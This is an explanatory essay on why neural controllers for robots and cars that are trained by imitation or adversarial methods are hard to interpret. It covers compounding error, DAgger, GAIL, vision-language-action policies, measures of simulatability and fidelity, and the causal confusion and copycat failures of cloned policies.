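# Why controllers trained by imitation or adversarial training are hard to explain

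## Learned controllers and how they are trained

A learned controller is a program that operates a robot, a car or another machine and gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules written by an engineer. Most current controllers of this kind are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Engineers commonly train these networks by imitation, in which the network copies recorded behaviour, and sometimes by one of several procedures that share the name "adversarial training". The resulting controllers can fold laundry or drive through a city, but it is hard to establish why one of them took a particular action. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists this lack of interpretability alongside two other known weaknesses,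 poor performance in unfamiliar settings and vulnerability to inputs altered by an attacker. Researchers have tried to describe such controllers in more readable terms, for example with small decision trees or with formulas of signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating when measured quantities must cross or respect thresholds.

### The basic terms

When a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk where a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, the state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian and how wet the road is. The car's computer never has the full state, only an observation, such as the current camera images and the speedometer reading. A parked van may hide the pedestrian from the cameras altogether. The policy, which engineers also call the controller, is the function that turns current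 observations, or observations over time, into the system's next action, here a change in steering, throttle or brake.

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, such as the car driving up to and over the crosswalk. A demonstration is a trajectory that an expert produces for the learner to copy. The expert is often a skilled person, but *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) notes that it can also be a slow planning algorithm. A reward is a number that scores each step by how well the task is going, such as a very large penalty for touching the pedestrian and a small one for every second of delay. In reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward and the policy improves by trial and error. In imitation learning, the policy learns from demonstrations instead, such as recordings of a driver braking, so nobody needs to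 write down a reward.

### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: predict the expert's action from the observation. The training program feeds the network each recorded observation, compares the network's output with what the expert did, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. In the notation of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, it looks for

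$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, $d_{\pi^*}$ is the distribution of states that the expert visits, and $\ell(s,\pi)$ is the penalty for departing from the expert's action in state $s$. The weak point is the subscript. The average runs over the states that the expert reaches, and once the learner is driving, it may reach others.

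ALVINN, an early driving network built at Carnegie Mellon University, already had this problem. It steered a converted van from a coarse camera image. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how a person drove the van for about five minutes while the network trained on the camera image and the driver's current steering direction. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the drive gave the network no examples of steering back to it. To supply them, Pomerleau shifted each image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of a quarter of a metre, and corrected the steering direction for each shifted copy.

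Without such a remedy, the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the run's length. Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, measured on the expert's states, and a run lasts $T$ steps. After one error the car may be somewhere no demonstration covered, and every later action may be wrong as well. The first error can come at any of $T$ steps, and up to $T$ steps of mistakes can follow, so the expected number of mistakes can reach $T^2\epsilon$. For a ten-second approach to the crosswalk with ten decisions a second and an error rate of one in a thousand, independent errors would average 0.1 per run, while the compounding bound is 10. Ross and colleagues note that some problems reach the quadratic rate, so a better proof would not remove it from the bound.

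*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems with continuous actions, such as a steering angle, in which a learned policy's error when it runs exceeds its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This happens even though the machine settles down by itself after a disturbance. With discrete actions, such as words or chess moves, the factor grows at most polynomially. The exponential result covers learners that have only a fixed set of demonstrations and produce a smooth, deterministic policy that reacts to the current state alone. Roughly, the demonstrations fit two different machines, each with its own expert, and a policy that imitates well on the demonstrated states will destabilise one of them.

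They also ran a simulation on one such system. Plain behavioural cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by refining random noise in several steps, did better, and it improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time (action chunking). Still, all the learned policies did worse in the end than sending no control signal. The remedies also make the policy harder to interpret, because these results favour policies that are random or plan several steps at once over smooth functions of the current state, which are about the simplest controllers possible.

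DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, addresses the cause instead. Ross and colleagues start with a policy trained on the expert's trajectories, as in behavioural cloning. That policy then drives, and the program records the states it reaches, including the bad ones. The expert labels each recorded state with the action he or she would have taken there. The program adds these pairs to the earlier data, trains again on the whole set, and repeats the cycle. At the crosswalk, the first policy may brake late and stop the car with its bumper over the line. No demonstration shows a car in that position, but after one round of labelling the data contain it, with the right response.

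This improves the guarantee. The extra cost over the expert is at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error on the states that the learners visited and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$. The expert can recover from stopping over the line but not from hitting the pedestrian, and in the worst case $u$ grows with $T$ and the improvement disappears. DAgger also needs the expert to stay available to label odd situations, which is easy for an algorithm but tedious for a person.

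### Copying through a reward or a discriminator

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer the reward that an expert seems to pursue. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as a shift from learning how an expert performs a task to learning why. Given many recordings of cars approaching crosswalks, such a method might infer a heavy penalty for coming close to pedestrians and a light one for delay. Ordinary reinforcement learning could then use those penalties to train a policy, perhaps for a heavier car or a different street. A reward is potentially easier to discuss than a neural network, so this work appeals to people interested in interpretability. However, the reward only describes the task, and the resulting policy is usually still a neural network.

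Adversarial imitation adds a second network, the discriminator, which scores how likely a piece of behaviour is to come from the expert. The policy and the discriminator train in alternation. The discriminator learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's demonstrations, and the policy learns to get the scores that expert behaviour gets. Most later work is modelled on Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), from 2016. Of the seven adversarial methods that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis tabulate, six train by acting in the environment. These six therefore expose the policy to its own mistakes during training, which behavioural cloning does not do, without needing an expert to label them.

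### Three meanings of "adversarially trained"

The phrase "adversarially trained" causes confusion because it has more than one meaning. One is training a policy against a discriminator so that it behaves like the expert. This leaves the policy network as opaque as cloning would and adds a second network. The discriminator's scores come from a network that would also need to be interpreted, so they cannot simply be treated as an explanation of what counts as expert behaviour.

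In robustness training, engineers alter the policy's inputs, typically by small amounts chosen to make it fail, and train it to act correctly anyway. They may use the same demonstrations as before, or none. At the crosswalk, the altered input could be a camera image with a faint pattern that makes an ordinary network miss the pedestrian. In principle, this training affects interpretability because cues that a tiny change can erase are no longer much use to the policy, so it may shift towards cues that a person would recognise. Whether this happens in practice has to be tested.

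Finally, a policy can train against an opponent, which is another agent with its own goal. For a car, the opponent could be a simulated pedestrian that is rewarded for every near-collision. This training aims to make the policy competent against an agent that adapts, and it doesn't require a discriminator or altered images. If anything, the policy becomes harder to interpret, because a habit of the car may be a response to some habit of the pedestrian it trained with. No one can discover that by examining the car's policy alone.

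### The controllers of 2025 and 2026

Much of current robot learning centres on the vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a large network that maps camera images and a worded instruction to robot actions. Developers build it by training a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text from the web, further on robot data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 model with 55 billion parameters (the weights and other numbers set during training). Most recent models have between 3 and 7 billion, and a newer group with fewer than one billion runs on consumer graphics cards. The usual inputs are one or more camera images, the instruction and, for robot arms, the robot's joint positions. Most VLA policies use only current inputs. Most of the policies that handle objects output a chunk of future actions, partly because chunks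 reduce compounding error.

Behavioural cloning is still central to training. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA policy trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories to make the recorded actions as probable as possible given the observation and the instruction. This objective is the one-line formula above with a particular penalty.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these systems in more detail. The policy, from the company Physical Intelligence, has about 5 billion parameters, of which 860 million belong to a separate part that generates the movements. It takes images from up to four cameras, each with up to six earlier frames, along with joint positions, text, and up to three pictures of how the scene should look shortly. It returns 50 actions at once, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before starting on the next set. Most of the robots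 run at 50 actions a second, so a single output can govern half a second of movement. Explaining one action therefore means explaining the short plan it belongs to.

The training data for π0.7 also differ from the textbook case, because they include failed attempts, runs by earlier versions of the policy, and runs that a person stepped in to correct. To keep the policy from copying the failures indiscriminately, the team labelled the data for speed, quality on a scale of one to five, and mistakes. When the robot is working, its prompt always specifies quality five and no mistakes. "It does what the demonstrators did" would therefore be a poor explanation of its behaviour, even though it is still trained to predict recorded actions.

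NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes a similar approach to driving. The inputs are images from several cameras at several moments, the car's own recent motion and, optionally, written navigation instructions. The model generates a short passage of reasoning, then a path for roughly the next six seconds as acceleration and curvature values. NVIDIA trained versions with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, first on recorded driving with labelled reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. The rewards included one for agreement between the reasoning and the path. In road tests, the system took 99 milliseconds per decision.

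Such a model's outputs can contain little information about its choices. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) compares several driving systems, including the later Alpamayo 1.5, which can propose many paths for the same scene. The released version gives no cost, confidence or likelihood for these paths. At the crosswalk, it could propose one path that brakes and another that does not, without providing a number to rank them.

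### Why printing the weights explains nothing

Anyone who has a policy's weights and the program that runs it can compute what it will do on any input. If the network is small enough, the weights can also serve as an explanation, as they did for ALVINN. The version of ALVINN that learned from a human driver had 960 image inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 steering outputs, for a total of 4,950 connections. Pomerleau drew the 960 weights leading into each hidden unit as a small picture, with white squares for weights that excite the unit and black squares for weights that inhibit it. After the network was trained on a two-lane highway, the pictures showed diagonal bands that detected the yellow line down the centre and the white line at the right edge.

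He had done the same with an earlier version, which also received readings from a laser range finder. In Pomerleau's *ALVINN*, one hidden unit acted as a filter for two possible road positions, and its outgoing weights supported the corresponding slight left and slight right turns. The weights from the range finder were small, which suggested that the network made little use of it. In an early example of testing an interpretation on the controller itself, Pomerleau fed in a constant, obstacle-free range image, and the driving did not get noticeably worse.

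None of this carries over to a policy like π0.7, which has about a million times as many weights as ALVINN. At 5,000 numbers per printed page, ALVINN's weights fit on one page and π0.7's need a million. Size is probably the lesser difficulty, since a computer can search a million pages. The greater difficulty is that only the first layer of a deep network connects directly to the image. ALVINN's input weights were attached to points in the image, so each had a location and a meaning that a person could see. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports 27 transformer blocks (the repeated unit of current language models) in Alpamayo's vision encoder and 36 more in the part that generates steering and acceleration. A weight in the middle of such a stack multiplies a quantity that all the earlier blocks computed together. Transformer blocks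 also recalculate, for every input, how much each piece of information contributes to the others, so the same weight can matter a great deal in one scene and hardly at all in the next. A reader therefore can't infer anything about how the policy responds to pedestrians from the value of one weight in the twentieth block.

Even the pictures of ALVINN's weights showed only which image features the network had learned to detect. Pomerleau said only that these features correlate with the correct steering direction. The weights would have been just as easy to read if the network had learned a cue that merely accompanied the driver's steering on the training road, instead of a sensible one such as a painted line.

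## What it means to explain a controller

Explaining a controller can mean explaining at least four different things: a single action, the whole policy, the task the policy performs, or the computation inside the network. Pomerleau's pictures of ALVINN's weights did not explain how the van would behave on an unfamiliar road or why it swerved at a particular moment.

### Four targets of explanation

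Suppose the car approaching the crosswalk brakes while the pedestrian is still waiting at the kerb. To explain that one action, an engineer might erase the pedestrian from the recorded camera image, run the policy again and find that it no longer brakes. To explain the whole policy, she would need to describe what it does in every situation, perhaps with a rule such as "brake when a person stands within two metres of the crosswalk and the car is less than 30 metres away". An explanation of the task would state the goal behind the behaviour, for example as a reward that weighs the pedestrian's safety against delay. An explanation of the computation would trace the steps inside the network, from the internal quantities that track the pedestrian to the brake command.

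An answer to one of these questions may not answer another. An engineer who erases the pedestrian from one image learns nothing about what the car does at night. A rule that matched the policy on every input would fully describe how the car behaves, but it wouldn't show how the network computes its outputs, because two networks can produce identical outputs by different steps. A correct statement of the task doesn't show that the policy achieves it, since a car trained to keep clear of pedestrians may still hit one in heavy rain. An engineer who has found a unit that responds to pedestrians doesn't yet know whether it contributed to this stop, because a red light could have produced the same command.

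Researchers have no agreed way of sorting explanations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers more than 250 papers and sorts methods by how they work and by whether they explain the policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. Methods for the policy include simpler substitute models and summaries made of selected trajectories. For a sequence, a method may pick out the moments that decided the final reward. For a single action, it may mark the parts of the input that influenced the choice. The sequence category is a useful addition because a question like "why did the car take 40 seconds to clear the junction?" is about a series of actions. But the scheme has no separate category for explanations of the task or the internal computation.

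An earlier survey with the same main title, by Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), divides the field differently, into the immediate context of single actions, the influence of training experience and of the environment or reward, and long-term behaviour. Milani and colleagues put a decision tree copied from a network under single actions, because a user can query it for the features behind each choice. Saulières puts the same kind of tree under the policy, because the main product is a readable policy and the explanation of any one action follows from it. Both placements are reasonable, so readers can learn little from a method's category about which questions its output can answer.

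### Simulatability, fidelity and validation

Simulatability is how well a person given the explanation can predict the policy's action. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the corresponding test as forward simulation: a person receives an explanation and an input and must work out the model's output, whether or not that output is right. If the policy would wrongly drive on at the crosswalk, "drives on" is the correct answer. For $N$ test situations $s_1,\dots,s_N$ and a policy $\pi$ with discrete actions, the score is

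$$\text{simulatability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{h(s_i)=\pi(s_i)\}$$

where $h(s_i)$ is the person's prediction and the term in braces counts 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the experimenter would measure the size of the error instead. No fixed protocol exists. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output.

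Fidelity is how closely an explanation or a simpler copy matches what the policy does. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) computes it as the percentage of states in which the copy and the original choose the same action. This is the formula above with the copy in place of the person, so a computer can calculate it alone. A person must still trust that agreement on the tested states extends to the states that matter, which it may not. If the car brakes in 2 per cent of the recorded states, a copy that never brakes but otherwise matches the policy has a fidelity of 98 per cent.

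Qian and colleagues found a related problem in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. A decision tree agreed with one network on 78.0 per cent of states, and a logistic regression, which weights the inputs to give each action a probability, agreed on 73.0 per cent. Yet the tree earned only 45.6 per cent of the network's total reward, while the regression earned 198.4 per cent. The researchers therefore treat reward as the main measure and fidelity, the rate of agreement, as a secondary one. That makes sense for someone who wants a replacement controller, but not for someone who wants to understand the network, because a copy that earns twice the reward is behaving differently from it.

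When people study a copy of a network, their errors add to the copy's. If a person predicts the copy correctly in 90 per cent of situations, and the copy matches the network in 80 per cent of the same situations, the person is guaranteed to predict the network correctly in only 70 per cent. The guaranteed share is always the sum of the two shares minus one. Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to infer actions from a tree, and scored the answers against the tree's outputs. This test measures the copy's simulatability, but working out how well people can predict the network also requires the copy's fidelity.

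Validation asks more of a person, who must judge whether everything a description permits is what the user wants. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, give an exact version for a game of capture the flag. They call a specification (a formal statement of what a robot's plan must satisfy) valid only if every plan that satisfies it wins the game, and they count it as invalid if no plan can satisfy it. With $\varphi$ for the specification and $W$ for the set of trajectories the user would accept, the condition is

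$$\emptyset \neq \{\tau : \tau \text{ satisfies } \varphi\} \subseteq W$$

Checking whether one recorded trajectory satisfies $\varphi$ takes much less work. A single bad trajectory that satisfies the specification proves it invalid, but finding even fifty good ones does not prove it valid.

### Transparency and explanation after the fact

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates two claims that people can make by calling a model "interpretable". One is about transparency, or how the model works. The other is about post-hoc (after-the-fact) explanation, or what else a person can learn from the model, perhaps without finding out how it works.

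Lipton divides transparency into three properties. A model is simulatable, in the strict sense used here, if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Someone with a good rule of thumb might predict the car's braking very well without being able to do this. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a decision tree node is labelled "distance to pedestrian under 10 metres". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance that the usual training procedure for deep networks will work on a new problem.

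After-the-fact explanations include sentences, pictures of what a network has learned, similar past cases, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. People also explain their own actions after the fact. Nobody can inspect a driver's neurons, but after braking for a pedestrian the driver can say "I saw her step forward". The process that produced that sentence may be separate from the one that moved the driver's foot. Lipton does not dismiss such explanations, but he asks anyone who offers one to state its purpose and show that it serves that purpose.

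A small tree that copies a driving network may itself be transparent, but as an account of the network it is an after-the-fact explanation. Milani and colleagues note that with copies in general, the user sees the approximate model and not the original policy. The user sees the policy that drives the car only if the engineers replace the network with the tree.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a controller is a table with 10,000 rows, one for each combination of 100 speeds and 100 distances to the nearest pedestrian, and each row gives a braking force. Anyone can find the row for 32 km/h and 14 metres within seconds, so predicting one action is easy. Reading the whole table at a row per second would take nearly three hours, and the reader would probably still be unable to tell whether the car ever brakes less hard as it gets closer to a pedestrian. Lipton notes a similar difference in decision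 trees, whose total size can grow much faster than the path to a single decision. A balanced tree with 10,000 leaves needs at most 14 comparisons per decision. He therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to compute a single output. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise warns that people can't work out a model's decision in their heads if it has a very large number of rules, even simple ones.

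A linear controller is far more compact, since each action is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) includes two simulated walking and running robots, each with 17 state inputs and 6 action values, so a linear controller for either one has 102 weights and 6 constants. The controller is simulatable, because a person with a calculator can compute its output exactly. But if the inputs have no names, it is not decomposable, because that person learns only that, say, action 3 rises by 0.4 when input 11 rises by 1.

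Unnamed inputs occur in practice. For the video game Ms. Pac-Man, Qian and colleagues used a network to compress the screen into 16 features, labelled F1 to F16, and built trees on those. One path leads to action 7 when F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08. They had a language model put this path into words, but the resulting sentence still referred only to F13, F7 and F11. In LunarLander the inputs are physical quantities, so a reader can understand from a path of the same length that the main engine fires when the craft is descending faster than one threshold and its rotation is below another. Even for LunarLander, the printed trees stop at depth three, while the reported scores were measured on the full trees.

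A formula can be short, have familiar variables and still be hard to validate. Let $d$ be the distance to the pedestrian in metres and $v$ the car's speed in metres per second, and take this STL formula:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(d < 10 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\,(v < 1))$$

The formula requires that whenever the pedestrian is less than 10 metres away, the car's speed falls below 1 metre per second at some moment in the next 3 seconds. A car can satisfy this and still hit the pedestrian, because at 10 metres per second it covers the 10 metres in one second and has two seconds left in which to brake. A car that stays parked a street away for ever also satisfies the formula. A reader who took the formula for a rule about stopping at pedestrians could check dozens of recorded runs against it and notice neither problem. Siu and colleagues gave people short STL specifications to validate, and the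 average participant got fewer than half of them right.

The remaining case is a fluent explanation that is false of the policy. Suppose the car's screen shows "Braking for the pedestrian" when the policy is in fact responding to the brake lights of the car ahead. Lipton describes a system that could produce such sentences. One model learned to choose actions by reinforcement learning, and another learned to turn the state into a verbal explanation like those human players had given. The second model was thus trained to say what a person would plausibly have said, whatever led the first model to act. Milani and colleagues warn that such explanations may increase trust without justifying it. A simulation test can expose the false explanation, but only if some test scenes contain a pedestrian without brake lights, or brake lights without a pedestrian. If the two always appear together, someone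 who believes the explanation will predict every stop correctly.

### The argument from size and named variables

Much of the literature still infers interpretability from the form of the model. Siu and colleagues report that researchers in formal logic seem to mean by "interpretable" that most or all numbers in a specification have a stated meaning and, sometimes, that it is not too large, without defining "too large". Work on trees relies on similar reasoning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, says that limiting a tree's depth ensures simulatability. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

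1. A person can read a small model from beginning to end.
2. If every variable has a familiar name, the person understands each step.
3. A person who understands each step understands the model as a whole.
4. Someone who understands the whole model can predict its outputs, notice its mistakes and foresee its consequences.
5. A model that gives people these abilities is interpretable. A small model with named variables is therefore interpretable.

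The claim about reading is hard to dispute. An input's name is a less reliable guide to what its weight means than it seems, because the meaning also depends on the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. The inference from the parts to the whole fails for the pedestrian formula above, because a reader can understand every symbol and still easily miss the collision.

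Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether size and visible workings give people these abilities. Across several experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Each person saw a model with either two or eight named inputs, with its weights either shown or hidden. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. As the argument predicts, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at working out what it would predict. But they didn't follow its advice significantly more closely, although doing so would have improved their estimates. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights were also less likely to correct the model's large errors on apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.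 That difference essentially disappeared when a note on the screen pointed out the unusual layout, which suggests that the visible weights had overloaded people's attention. Estimating apartment prices is very different from braking, and the participants were lay users. Still, the argument assumes that certain abilities go together, and in these experiments a small, visible model helped people predict its outputs but didn't help them notice its mistakes.

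Critics object that size and names are stand-ins for understanding that hardly anyone has tested on users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could identify only 128, or 0.7 per cent, that tested their explanations on people. They searched for words in titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some studies, but they note that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7 per cent. They also reject explainability by design and concise explanations as reasons to skip such tests, since a short text in one's own language can be baffling. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) still uses smaller size as its measure of interpretability. It states that human studies have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural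 policies, and cites Lipton among others. But Lipton's 2016 essay reports no human study and denies that trees are intrinsically interpretable. Kohler and colleagues offer better support, citing user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than models built from equations.

Researchers usually give practical reasons for not running user studies. Kohler and colleagues point out that these studies take time, a varied group of participants and ethical review, and that their results hold only for particular users, a particular application and a particular definition of interpretability. They use running time and program size as substitutes for simulatability. The demands of user studies are a fair reason to want a substitute. But the dependence on task and user seems to me to count against one, because a measure such as node count stays the same whether the reader is a passenger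 with two seconds or an accident investigator with two weeks. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept measures that involve no people, but consider them most appropriate once human experiments have shown that the type of model is interpretable. For researchers who cannot recruit specialists, they suggest giving lay participants simplified tasks, such as forward simulation.

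## Why copied behaviour does not reveal the reasons for it

Demonstrations record what an expert did, but not why. If pedestrians and the brake lights of the car ahead always appear together, the recordings look the same whichever one the driver was watching. A policy that copies the driver can learn either habit, and its accuracy on the recordings may not show which.

### The dashboard light

Suppose engineers train a policy on 1,000 camera frames from one drive. The driver brakes for pedestrians in 100 of them, in two separate stretches of 50 in the middle of the drive. The camera also sees a dashboard light that shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" gets the first frame of each stretch wrong, because the driver is already braking but the light is still off. It gets the other 49 right, then gets the frame just after the stretch wrong,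 because the driver has released the brake but the light is still on. That makes four errors in 1,000 frames, an accuracy of 99.6 per cent.

A car that follows this rule on the road will never brake if it sets off with its brake released, because the light comes on only after the car has braked and the car brakes only if the light is on. The rule still gets a high accuracy score because, as with fidelity, the many frames without braking dominate the score. A sensible policy that brakes for pedestrians but misjudges ten frames gets 99.0 per cent, which is lower than the light rule's score. More recordings of the same driver wouldn't help an engineer choose between the two, because the light follows the brake in those as well.

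If a policy uses this rule, a saliency map should highlight the dashboard light. That map would describe the policy correctly, although it would look wrong to anyone who expected it to highlight the pedestrian. An explanation that cited the pedestrian would be correct for the driver but wrong for the policy.

In this example, four frames at least count against the light. Sometimes the recordings contain no such evidence, as Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, show for linear policies. Let $p$ be 1 when a pedestrian is in the road and 0 otherwise, let $c$ be 1 when the car ahead shows its brake lights, and let the braking force be

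$$u = w_p\,p + w_c\,c$$

Suppose the driver responds only to pedestrians, so $w_p=1$ and $w_c=0$. If $p$ and $c$ are equal in every recorded frame, all weights that add up to 1 fit the recordings perfectly, including $(w_p, w_c)$ = (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1). When a pedestrian later steps out with no car ahead, these three policies brake with zero, half and double the right force. Adding more demonstrations in which $p$ and $c$ are equal does not help determine which weights are right.

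### Causal confusion in experiments

The dashboard light example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which gave the problem its name. Causal confusion is a learned policy's reliance on a cue that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. The researchers imagine two identical networks, only one of which sees the dashboard. The other drives better, despite having less information. They treat worse behaviour with more information as the telltale symptom of causal confusion. It appears when the policy takes control, because its own actions then determine what the light shows. Causal confusion is therefore one source of the compounding error that affects cloned policies.

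Their experiments added such a cue on purpose. The tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version, the policy also received the previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit printed on the screen. In the other, it received random noise instead of the number, or the screen without the digit. Both versions used the same networks and demonstrations, and all the policies made almost no errors on held-out expert data. Without the cue, reward approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, but policies with the cue needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy with the cue predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

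The same problem may also occur where nobody planted a cue. De Haan and colleagues reprint another team's results for two policies that drove in the video game GTA V and were identical except that one also received the car's recent path. The policy with the path predicted held-out expert actions better, but it averaged 6.49 collisions against the other's 3.38 and needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30. This evidence is only suggestive, because the collision counts varied widely between runs and the original team had not attributed the result to causal confusion.

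In MountainCar, statistical tests on the recordings could not separate the true causes of the expert's actions from the planted cue. The cue carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's action, while the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707. Standard causal discovery algorithms test whether a variable still adds information when the previous state and action are known. None of the three variables added more than 0.027 bits, so such an algorithm would identify none of them as a cause. The test fails because the car's current position and speed follow exactly from the previous state and action, so they can't add any information.

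de Haan and colleagues therefore intervene, in two stages. They first train one network to act under every possible assumption about which inputs matter. With $n$ input variables $X$, a list $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones states which variables count as causes, and the policy is

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G])$$

where $f_\phi$ is the network and $\odot$ multiplies each input by its entry in $G$, so that a zero deletes the input. During training, $G$ changes at random, and the network learns to do its best with whatever remains. In the second stage, a search looks for the right $G$. It can run the policy under different lists and compare the total reward of each run, or it can collect states where the lists lead to different actions and ask the expert what to do there.

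On MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of runs brought the reward close to that of a policy without the cue, and the search found the correct causes. DAgger, which also queries the expert, needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to get similar rewards. In the Atari games, a separate network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Searching by reward improved play in all three games, but querying the expert did not work.

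The final list this remedy produces shows exactly which inputs the policy ignores, because an input multiplied by zero cannot affect the action. It does not show how the policy uses the others. In the games, the entries also have no names. To interpret them for Pong, the researchers changed the excluded numbers and reconstructed the screen. The printed digit changed, while the ball and paddles stayed in place. A search by reward also finds the list that works best, which may not be the list of things the expert attended to. The two matched in MountainCar and Hopper, where the researchers could check because they had planted the cue themselves.

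*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to remove irrelevant features from a policy's input without using rewards or asking the expert further questions. The method randomises the starting conditions of the demonstrations. It deletes an observed feature if no starting condition is statistically related to both that feature and the expert's next few actions. At the crosswalk, the engineers would vary where the pedestrian stands at the start. Her position would not affect the dashboard light, because nobody has braked yet, so the method would remove the light. Under the paper's assumptions, the method never removes a true cause of the expert's actions. It may keep some irrelevant features, so the remaining inputs are only candidates for the policy's reasons.

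The adversarial imitation method GAIL avoided this problem on Hopper, where it learned equally well with and without the planted cue. This is probably because a policy that acts during training meets the consequences of relying on the cue. However, GAIL took about 1,500 runs, and it never did better than chance in the Atari games. Even on Hopper, it produced a better policy without any statement of what that policy relied on.

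### Repeating the last action

A policy can infer the previous action even if no light or digit displays it. Two successive camera frames show whether the car is slowing down, and hence whether the brake was on. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting copycat problem, in which the policy learns to repeat the expert's last action instead of choosing the next one. In the paper's example, a driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that repeats the last action matches the driver at every step except the one where the driver switches pedals, but when it controls the car itself, it never pulls away.

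They looked for this habit in six simulated robots whose policies saw current and previous joint positions, but no speeds. For each robot, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine, once on the expert's runs and once on the cloned policy's. The clone's actions were easier to predict in all six cases. On Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. A two-legged walker fell because its right knee kept repeating its earlier movement, and some copies of a running robot never started to run. Clones that were more repetitive relative to their expert tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward.

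The proposed remedy uses a different kind of adversary, a network that learns to predict the previous action from the policy's internal summary of the scene, rather than one that compares behaviour with the expert's or alters inputs. The policy is trained to make this prediction impossible. A driver who is braking now was probably braking a moment ago, so removing every trace of the previous action would also remove information useful for predicting the current one. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the current action as well, so that the policy learns to remove only what the current action doesn't already reveal about the previous one. They also limit how much information the summary can carry.

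With both measures, the average reward rose from 592 to 1,296 on the walker, where the expert scored 2,428, and from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper, where the expert scored 1,780. On a simulated humanoid, it rose only from 565 to 671, compared with the expert's 4,963. The researchers also report that gains on tasks with camera images were not yet significant, which limits the method's usefulness for current robot policies.

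Accuracy on the demonstrations can be a poor guide to how much reward a policy earns. In one comparison on Hopper, the policy trained with the adversary but without the information limit had about ten times the error of plain cloning in predicting the expert's next action, yet it earned more than twice the reward.

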